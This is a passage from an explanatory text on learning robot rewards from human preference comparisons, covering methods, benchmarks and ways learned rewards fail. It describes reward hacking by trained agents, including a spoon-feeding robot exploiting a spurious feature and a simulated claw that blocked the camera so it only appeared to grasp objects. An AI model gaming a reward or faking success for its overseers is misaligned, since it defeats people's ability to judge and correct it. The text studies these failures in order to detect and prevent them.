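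As in the pushing task mentioned earlier, a good score can come from the recordings rather than the answers. In a soccer task, OPRIDE scored 45.4, while an agent trained on the *opposite* of the true reward scored 44.0. In a task of pushing a coffee mug, however, OPRIDE scored 59.4 and the agent trained on the opposite reward scored 0.7. Zhou and Biyik therefore trained two extra policies for every task, one on the true reward and one with every reward set to zero. A learned reward is demonstrably useful only if its policy clearly beats the zero-reward policy.

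In a further test with human answers, 15 people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per Atari game. OPRIDE scored highest in all five games, but the test used too many people and answers to show much about what one owner could teach. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reduces the number of answers needed in another way, by first learning about the recorded data without any reward. It matched or outperformed earlier methods with substantially fewer answers.

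### Planning with a learned model of the environment

A robot that can practise, but only a little, can learn to predict the effects of its actions and then rehearse inside its own predictions. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, combine this with preference learning. UBP2 stands for Uncertainty-Balanced Preference Planning. It starts with no recordings and no pre-trained models, and learns an ensemble for each of three things: the reward, the *dynamics* (how actions change the state) and the long-term value. Before every action, it does the following:

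1. Draw 512 sequences of actions, each 7 or 11 steps long, from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Predict where each sequence leads and score it.
3. Refit the distribution to the best 64 sequences, and repeat the search six times in all.
4. Carry out only the first action of the resulting plan, then plan again from the new state.

The score of a sequence with H steps is

sum over steps t of γᵗ (r + λ₁σ_r + λ₂σ_d) + γᴴ (q + λ₃σ_q)

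Here r is the predicted reward and q is the predicted value after the last step. The three σ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value, and the program adjusts their weights λ as it learns. Because uncertainty *adds* to the score, the robot favours behaviour it is uncertain about. Once the person has answered all the questions, the robot stops planning and uses a policy it has trained in the meantime.

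Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten robot-arm tasks with a scripted teacher that gave between 500 and 10,000 answers, depending on the task. They averaged the success rate over a million training steps, so methods that learned faster scored higher. UBP2 averaged 76.1%, compared with 62.6% for a version that didn't use uncertainty and about 61% for two methods that learn no model of the environment. It had the highest score on nine of the ten tasks, but scored only 29.9% on hammering, the hardest task, even with 10,000 answers.

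| Part removed from UBP2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1% |
| Bonus for uncertainty about the reward | 75.5% |
| Bonus for uncertainty about the value | 74.3% |
| Bonus for uncertainty about the dynamics | 69.8% |
| UBP2's rule for choosing questions | 69.3% |
| All four | 62.6% |

The bonus for uncertainty about the reward made almost no difference on average. Exploring unfamiliar physics mattered more, as did the rule for choosing questions. That rule scores each question by adding the predicted chance that the first clip is better to the ensemble's disagreement about that chance, so it can favour a question whose answer is nearly certain. A question scores 0.95 if all the networks predict 95%, but only 0.8 if half predict 20% and half predict 80%, even though only the second question provides any information (0.28 bits). In these tests, the rule still worked better on difficult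 tasks than choosing by disagreement or predictive entropy, perhaps because the teacher saw more good behaviour.

UBP2 mainly reduces the amount of practice the robot needs. At 4 seconds per answer, 500 answers would take an owner about half an hour, and 10,000 would take 11 hours. UBP2 also depends on how well the robot can predict what will happen. When the robot had to learn from images, UBP2 did better than the methods without a model at walking but worse at running.

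Nabail and colleagues also prove that the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero over many episodes, provided the errors in the value estimates shrink too. The proof covers an idealised version with Gaussian processes and a perfect planner, whereas the real system uses neural ensembles. It also doesn't establish how many answers the reward model needs.

### Average, pessimistic or optimistic

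OPRIDE uses uncertainty to encourage caution, while UBP2 uses it to encourage exploration. Earlier methods differed in the same way. Nabail and colleagues contrast MOPO (2020), which subtracts uncertainty about the dynamics from the reward, with RUNE (2022), which adds uncertainty about the reward.

Suppose the robot considers two rewards equally likely and can carry the cup along one of three routes.

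| | Total under reward 1 | Total under reward 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide route | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct route | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Route behind the screen | 12 | −6 | 3 |

The robot takes the direct route if it optimises the average, the wide route if it is pessimistic and compares the worst totals, and the route behind the screen if it is optimistic and compares the best totals.

Optimising the average reward is the right choice for a finished robot if its belief about the reward is trustworthy and its mistakes are tolerable, because this gives the highest expected reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the robot only has to optimise for the average weights. Zhou and Biyik do the equivalent with neural networks by labelling each recorded state with the average reward from all their sampled networks.

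Pessimism is better when a mistake would be serious or when the robot has no way to correct it. In the example, a pessimistic robot gives up half a point on average to avoid any risk of a bad carry. Pessimism also suits training from recorded data, where the agent cannot try an action and find out that the reward model overrated it.

Optimism makes sense while the robot can still learn and mistakes do little harm. Going behind the screen scores 1.5 points less on average than the direct route. But if the owner's verdict then settles which reward is right, the robot can go behind the screen under reward 1 and take the wide route under reward 2, averaging 8 points per carry instead of 4.5. The next carry would then make up for the points lost in the trial. The trial does no harm in a simulator, but on a real desk the −6 might stand for a ruined laptop, so the robot should ask about a simulated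 clip instead.

The undetermined constant also affects which route a pessimistic or optimistic robot chooses. If every route takes the same number of steps, subtracting 10 from all the totals under reward 1 changes no predicted answer and leaves the direct route with the highest average. The reward 1 totals for the wide route, the direct route and the route behind the screen become −6, −1 and 2, and their worst totals across the rewards become −6, −1 and −6. The pessimistic robot therefore switches to the direct route, and the optimistic robot switches to the wide one. The robot can avoid this by scoring every route relative to a familiar one, such as the wide route. The direct route then scores +5 or −4, and the route behind the screen +8 or −10, whatever the constant.

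A robot could also learn optimistically and then act pessimistically after training. Nabail and colleagues tried this on four tasks by subtracting the uncertainty terms during evaluation. Success fell from 77.7% to 30.8% at opening a drawer and from 86.2% to 51.0% at pressing a coffee machine's button, but only from 89.5% to 85.9% at opening a tap. They suspect that their uncertainty estimates are useful for deciding what to explore but a poor measure of danger. They also seem to have replaced the trained policy with the planner for this test, which may explain some of the drop.

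## Testing the result and recognising failures

A trained policy can earn a high learned reward and still do something the person dislikes. The usual test of a learned reward is to hold back some of the person's answers and count how many the reward predicts correctly. A reward can do very well on this test and still produce such a policy.

### Right about 95% of comparisons

Suppose the robot has 1,000 routes for carrying the cup. In 975 of them, the cup stays over the desk and passes within 40 cm of the laptop. In the other 25, it passes more than 40 cm away and goes past the edge of the desk. The owner's reward is 1 point per 10 cm of clearance from the laptop if the cup stays over the desk, and minus 1 point per 10 cm if it goes past the edge.

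The robot learns from 20 comparisons of random routes. There is a 36% chance that none of them includes a route over the edge. In that case, the answers perfectly fit a simpler rule that gives 1 point per 10 cm everywhere. The owner then answers more random comparisons as a test. The rule correctly predicts the answers for the 95% of random pairs in which both routes stay over the desk, but gets the other 5% wrong.

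| | Clearance | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical route | 20 cm | 2 | 2 |
| Best route | 40 cm | 4 | 4 |
| Route the robot picks | 60 cm | 6 | −6 |

The rule is wrong about only 25 of the routes (2.5%), but those 25 have the highest learned reward. A robot that optimises the learned reward therefore hangs the cup over the edge every time, compared with one time in 40 for a robot that picks routes at random. A better test would use pairs drawn from the 50 routes with the highest learned reward, where the rule predicts only about a quarter of the answers correctly.

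### Harder search, worse behaviour

Optimisation selects behaviour that the reward model scores highly, and some of those high scores are errors. This caused the endless Pong rallies described earlier, when Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start. The reward model had captured only part of the game's reward, and the agent maximised that part. The typical sign of this failure is that the learned reward keeps rising while the person's opinion of the behaviour stays the same or gets worse. In language models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the failure can produce repetitive or overly long answers.

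Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how the damage grows with the strength of the search. Their planner starts from a policy copied from recorded behaviour. At every step it draws 256 variations on that policy's plan, scores them with the learned reward and carries out the first action of their weighted average. A gentle search gives every plan some weight, while a hard search gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring plan. The table gives the true reward collected.

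| Task and source of the reward | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, true reward | 884 | 980 |
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd answers | 480 | 262 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 scripted answers | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 2,000 scripted answers | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 scripted answers | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate, 2,000 scripted answers | 977 | 319 |

With more answers, hard search became safe on the drawer task but not on the plate task. Across the experiments, the learned rewards predicted between 75% and 97% of held-out answers, but hard search still cut the true reward by up to 76%. On the one-legged Hopper, hard search did worse even with the true reward, because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead and does not predict a fall. Some of the loss on that task is therefore not caused by the learned reward.

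They also proved a limit on the damage. If the planner averages the best k of N plans, then

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ × √(N/k − 1)

Here σ is the spread of the reward model's errors across the plans the planner is comparing. An error that affects all the plans equally does no harm. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. Averaging the highest-scoring half of 256 plans has a predicted gain of 0.8 and a guaranteed gain of 0.3. Taking only the highest-scoring plan has a predicted gain of about 2.8 but a worst-case loss of about 5.

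This suggests estimating σ from comparisons of the planner's own proposals and limiting the search accordingly. With 100 such comparisons, the planner kept 86 to 94% of the copied policy's reward on the drawer and plate tasks. This prevents most of the damage but gives up the improvement the search was supposed to bring. A program answered the 100 comparisons using the true reward, but a household robot would have to ask its owner, and 100 questions is more than most small-feature methods use in total. If the owner makes the same mistake in these answers as in the earlier ones, the method cannot detect it. Having someone label the planner's own trajectories helped most.

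*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* uses a similar idea when choosing questions. It prioritises trajectories with a high optimistic score (the estimated reward plus a multiple of its uncertainty), so the person can correct overrated behaviour. The reward is a tree of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a measured distance exceeds a threshold. A person can read the tree and might notice that it has no test for the edge of the desk. Pessimism about uncertain rewards, discussed in the previous section, is another defence.

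### Features that merely accompany success

In the desk example, clearance matched what the owner wanted in almost every comparison. Learned rewards often rely on such correlations. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it backwards towards the head brought it closer to the mouth. The reward network learned to reward moving backwards, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

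They trained each reward on 52,326 error-free comparisons from a program. The trajectories ranged from expert to completely random behaviour.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point with a two-joint arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded itself up and spun. Joint speed correlated slightly with reward in the training data, and spinning made the joints move far faster than they ever had in that data. The arm did much better when the researchers removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds. Removing them did not help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward depends on.

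Bad behaviour can also come from poor reinforcement learning. To tell this apart from a faulty reward, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and a policy known to be good. In the feeding task, the trained policy scored 277 points and the good one 124, so the reward was at fault. In a running task with the same number of comparisons, the trained policy scored only 191 points and the good one 816, so the training had failed. A household robot could run the same check using one good carry demonstrated by its owner.

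Two obvious remedies did not work in their tests. Penalising the agent for leaving the states in the training data made the results worse, because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too. Fifty rounds of questions about the agent's latest behaviour also left performance poor, although they describe this test as preliminary. This result conflicts with Christiano and colleagues' experience in Pong, so continued questioning seems to help with some errors but not all.

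Another remedy is to ask the person why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every question the large box is red and the small one is blue, so the answers cannot show whether size or colour matters. The short reason "because it picks up the large box" settles it. Their method works as follows:

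1. A language model turns the reason into a vector.
2. The program splits each trajectory's vector into a part that points along the reason and a remainder.
3. Training makes the part along the reason explain the answer. In one version, it also pushes the remainders of the two trajectories to earn equal reward.

When the test conditions changed, such as when colours were swapped, this method predicted comparisons up to 1.5 times as accurately as the methods it was tested against. On new tasks, policies trained on its rewards performed up to twice as well. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adds reasons to comparisons, for robots that have to move safely and predictably around people. Giving reasons takes the owner more time per question, but may be worth it when there are only 20 questions.

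### A feature that the reward cannot measure

When a reward network lacks a relevant feature, it relies on other features instead. Tien and colleagues repeated the feeding task without including the food's location in the reward network's input. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network had all the relevant information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any information about the food, so that information was necessary for learning the reward but not for performing the task.

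A network can also fail to learn a feature from its inputs. In the itch task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network received all these measurements but did not learn to combine them, even when it was made larger and given more data. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input for whether a scratch had just occurred.

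Asking the owner the same questions more than once can help reveal a missing feature. If the repeated answers suggest that the owner is 95% reliable, a complete reward should predict about 95% of the answers. If the learned reward predicts only 75%, it is probably missing something the owner cares about or has the wrong form. This gap may not appear if another feature is correlated with the missing one. For example, if a stack of papers always lies next to the laptop, distance from the laptop will predict the owner's answers about the papers until someone moves the stack.

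### Rewards that cannot train a new agent

A learned reward can produce good behaviour in the agent trained alongside it but not in a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing each learned reward and training new agents on it from scratch. In the simulated running task HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original agent trained between question sessions while keeping the number of answers fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Longer training between sessions improved the original agent's performance but worsened that of the new agents.

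This is probably because a skilled agent produces mostly good clips. In the coffee task, a robot that already carries well would ask its owner to compare careful carries that differ only slightly. A new robot starts by dropping the cup, and the reward function has learned little about which drops are less bad. Asking only about recent behaviour, as Hu and colleagues recommend, helps the first agent but could make this problem worse.

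A second experiment used a simple world with two rooms, where the agent was supposed to stay in the inner room. The original agent rarely left it, so the reward network had little data about the outer room and gave some places there very high rewards by accident. New agents trained on a single network often went to those places and earned almost no true reward. Every new agent trained on the average of five networks did at least as well as the original agent, because the networks made different errors and averaging reduced them.

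McKinney and colleagues used scripted answers and simple tasks. Longer practice did not clearly cause this problem in their small grid worlds. An owner who keeps the original policy and never changes the task may not need to worry about it. The problem matters if the owner buys a new robot or wants to retrain the old one with a better algorithm.

### Examples of bad behaviour

Both the feeding robot and the two-room agent lacked examples of what goes wrong. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robot reward models generally have this problem, because researchers train them mostly on successful recordings and often discard the failures. They tested three general-purpose models that score videos of a robot doing a task described in words. The models ordered 72 to 77% of pairs of videos as human judges did when the task was picking and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% when it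 was using tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot lifted a lid as instructed but knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models still gave high rewards.

One of the models, which uses GPT-5 to score the frames, was then given examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On harder tasks, such as pouring and using tools, accuracy improved only when the videos included a score for each moment of the failure, and the gain was about 10%. The examples came from the same benchmark and kinds of task as the test, so a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen might benefit less.

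One objection is that cameras miss forces, sounds and touch, so the models lack information rather than examples. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged these behaviours accurately without such signals. Another objection is that measuring a model's uncertainty would be easier than collecting failures. They answer that a model trained only on successes gives no basis for estimating how often it will reward a failure. They are more open to combining learned rewards with explicit rules that a program can check.

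A single owner cannot supply many examples of failure, and creating one deliberately could mean damaging a real laptop with spilled coffee. The owner can judge simulated spills instead, as in the ReQueST experiments, and a manufacturer could collect examples of failure from many robots in advance.

### Wrong answers and changes of mind

Held-out accuracy can miss the damage done by a few wrong answers. Tien and colleagues simulated users who answered according to the Bradley–Terry model and got fewer than 3% of comparisons wrong. The learned rewards still predicted held-out answers well, but the policies trained on them did much worse. In one comparison, a reward that predicted 99.5% of validation answers led to worse behaviour than one trained on fewer answers, which predicted 98.5%. Wrong assumptions about the noise add to the problem, as the section on answer models explained.

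Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, argue that learning a separate reward for each user is unstable when answers are few and noisy. They sort users into a small number of groups with similar preferences, then learn one reward and one policy for each group. In simulated walking and running tasks, this worked better than separate rewards under those conditions. A manufacturer also has fewer policies to check for safety. But a user whose preferences match no group gets the nearest group's policy.

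If the owner's taste changes, the old answers become wrong all at once. Suppose an owner gives 20 answers in favour of the wide route, then buys a waterproof laptop and starts to prefer the direct one. If all answers count equally, the robot needs 20 opposite answers to return to even odds. If each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, six are enough. However, this also limits the robot's evidence to the equivalent of at most ten answers. Accidental answers are scattered over time, whereas after a change of taste the learned reward predicts old answers well and new ones badly, so the robot should check the reward's accuracy by date to distinguish the two.

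### Scripted teachers that flatter a method

Most experiments cannot detect such a change, because a program with a fixed reward answers the questions. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on preferences uses such a program instead of people because of the cost. The program usually makes no mistakes, never gets tired and bases its answers on the same total reward that the researchers later use to measure success. Its answers can also depend on things that people cannot see in the clips, such as motor forces. The standard simulated robot tasks penalise large forces, and Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people could not see them.

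Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark with more realistic scripted teachers. One gives perfect answers, and each of the other five has a single flaw or habit:

- It answers with Bradley–Terry noise.
- It gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- It skips questions in which both clips are bad.
- It calls clips equal when their rewards are close.
- It gives more weight to the end of a clip, so a step ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

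"B-Pref: Benchmarking Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning" used simulated teachers to test PEBBLE and Preference PPO on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Three of the researchers had also developed PEBBLE. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties. On the four-legged robot, these last two teachers were more useful than the perfect one. Both methods often did badly with the two teachers that gave wrong answers. Label smoothing, a standard technique that makes a network less confident in each answer, did not solve the problem.

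Even these teachers differ from people, because they have one flaw at a time and their underlying reward never changes. Results from a scripted teacher can mislead. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, hard search left the drawer shut in 9 of 20 runs when the reward was learned from 500 answers by a scripted teacher that was right about 87% of the time. Bakshi and Bose then labelled pairs themselves without knowing which clip had the higher true reward. They were right about 98% of the time when they chose a clip, yet with their answers the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. On the plate task, however, the planner exploited rewards learned from human answers less than those learned from scripted ones.

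When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked significantly better than a program's error-free answers. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided the learning well.

### Comparing the learned reward with the true one

In simulation, researchers know the true reward and can compare it with the learned one directly. With weighted features, they usually measure the angle between the two lists of weights, or its cosine:

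alignment = (w · ŵ) / (|w| × |ŵ|)

An alignment of 1 means that the learned and true weights have the same proportions, but the result depends on the units. In an earlier example, the owner's reward is 10 per metre of clearance minus 1 per second. If the robot has learned 2 per metre minus 1 per second, the alignment is 0.93. If clearance is measured in centimetres, the owner's clearance weight becomes 0.1 and the robot's 0.02, and the alignment rises to 0.997. In both cases, the robot undervalues clearance by a factor of five. It takes the 8-second route that passes 0.2 m from the laptop, although the owner prefers the 12-second route that stays 1 m away. Dividing each feature by its typical spread makes the measure more meaningful, but it still does not distinguish errors that change the best route from those that do not.

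Neural rewards have no comparable list of weights. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the EPIC distance mentioned earlier (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which works for any form of reward. It first removes *shaping*, meaning extra rewards that cancel out over a complete run, such as a point for each step towards the goal and minus a point for each step back. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations:

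distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a positive scale factor or a constant, and 1 for exact opposites. In the paper's experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in new environments.

The measured distance between a learned reward and the true one depends heavily on which situations the researcher chooses. Tien and colleagues compared rewards for a feeding task learned from noisy answers with those learned from perfect answers. The reward from noisy answers was closer to the true one in the situations used for learning (0.136 against 0.165) but farther from it in the situations the trained agents reached (0.164 against 0.130). When the network had no information about the food, however, the distance was large in both sets of situations (0.68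 and 0.70), so the measure did detect the missing feature.

EPIC has other limits. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that to remove shaping, EPIC must evaluate the learned reward outside its training data, where its values are unreliable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that calculating EPIC exactly requires every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments. EPIC has a proven bound on how much reward the resulting policy can lose, but *STARC* (2023) proved that, for any distance of this kind, a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

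### Testing without the true reward

A manufacturer cannot use these measures on a household robot, because nobody knows the owner's true reward. It can still train several new agents on the frozen reward and check whether they behave as well as the original. Several are necessary because a single agent may fail by chance. Success shows that the reward can be used to train a new agent in that environment with that algorithm, but a stronger optimiser may still find an error in the reward, and the new agents may share an unnoticed fault with the original.

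Someone eventually has to watch the behaviour, because no other test measures what the owner wants, but this test depends on what the owner can see. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment, first described in 2017, in which people taught a simulated claw to grasp objects while watching from a single camera. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. A second camera angle, or a measurement of whether the object had left the table, would have exposed the failure.

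A few good runs are also weak evidence against rare failures. If a policy spills the cup in one carry out of 50, an owner who watches ten carries has only an 18% chance of seeing a spill, and would have to watch about 150 to have a 95% chance. The robot can make better use of the owner's time by practising thousands of carries in simulation and showing the owner those with the highest learned reward and those least like anything the owner has judged.
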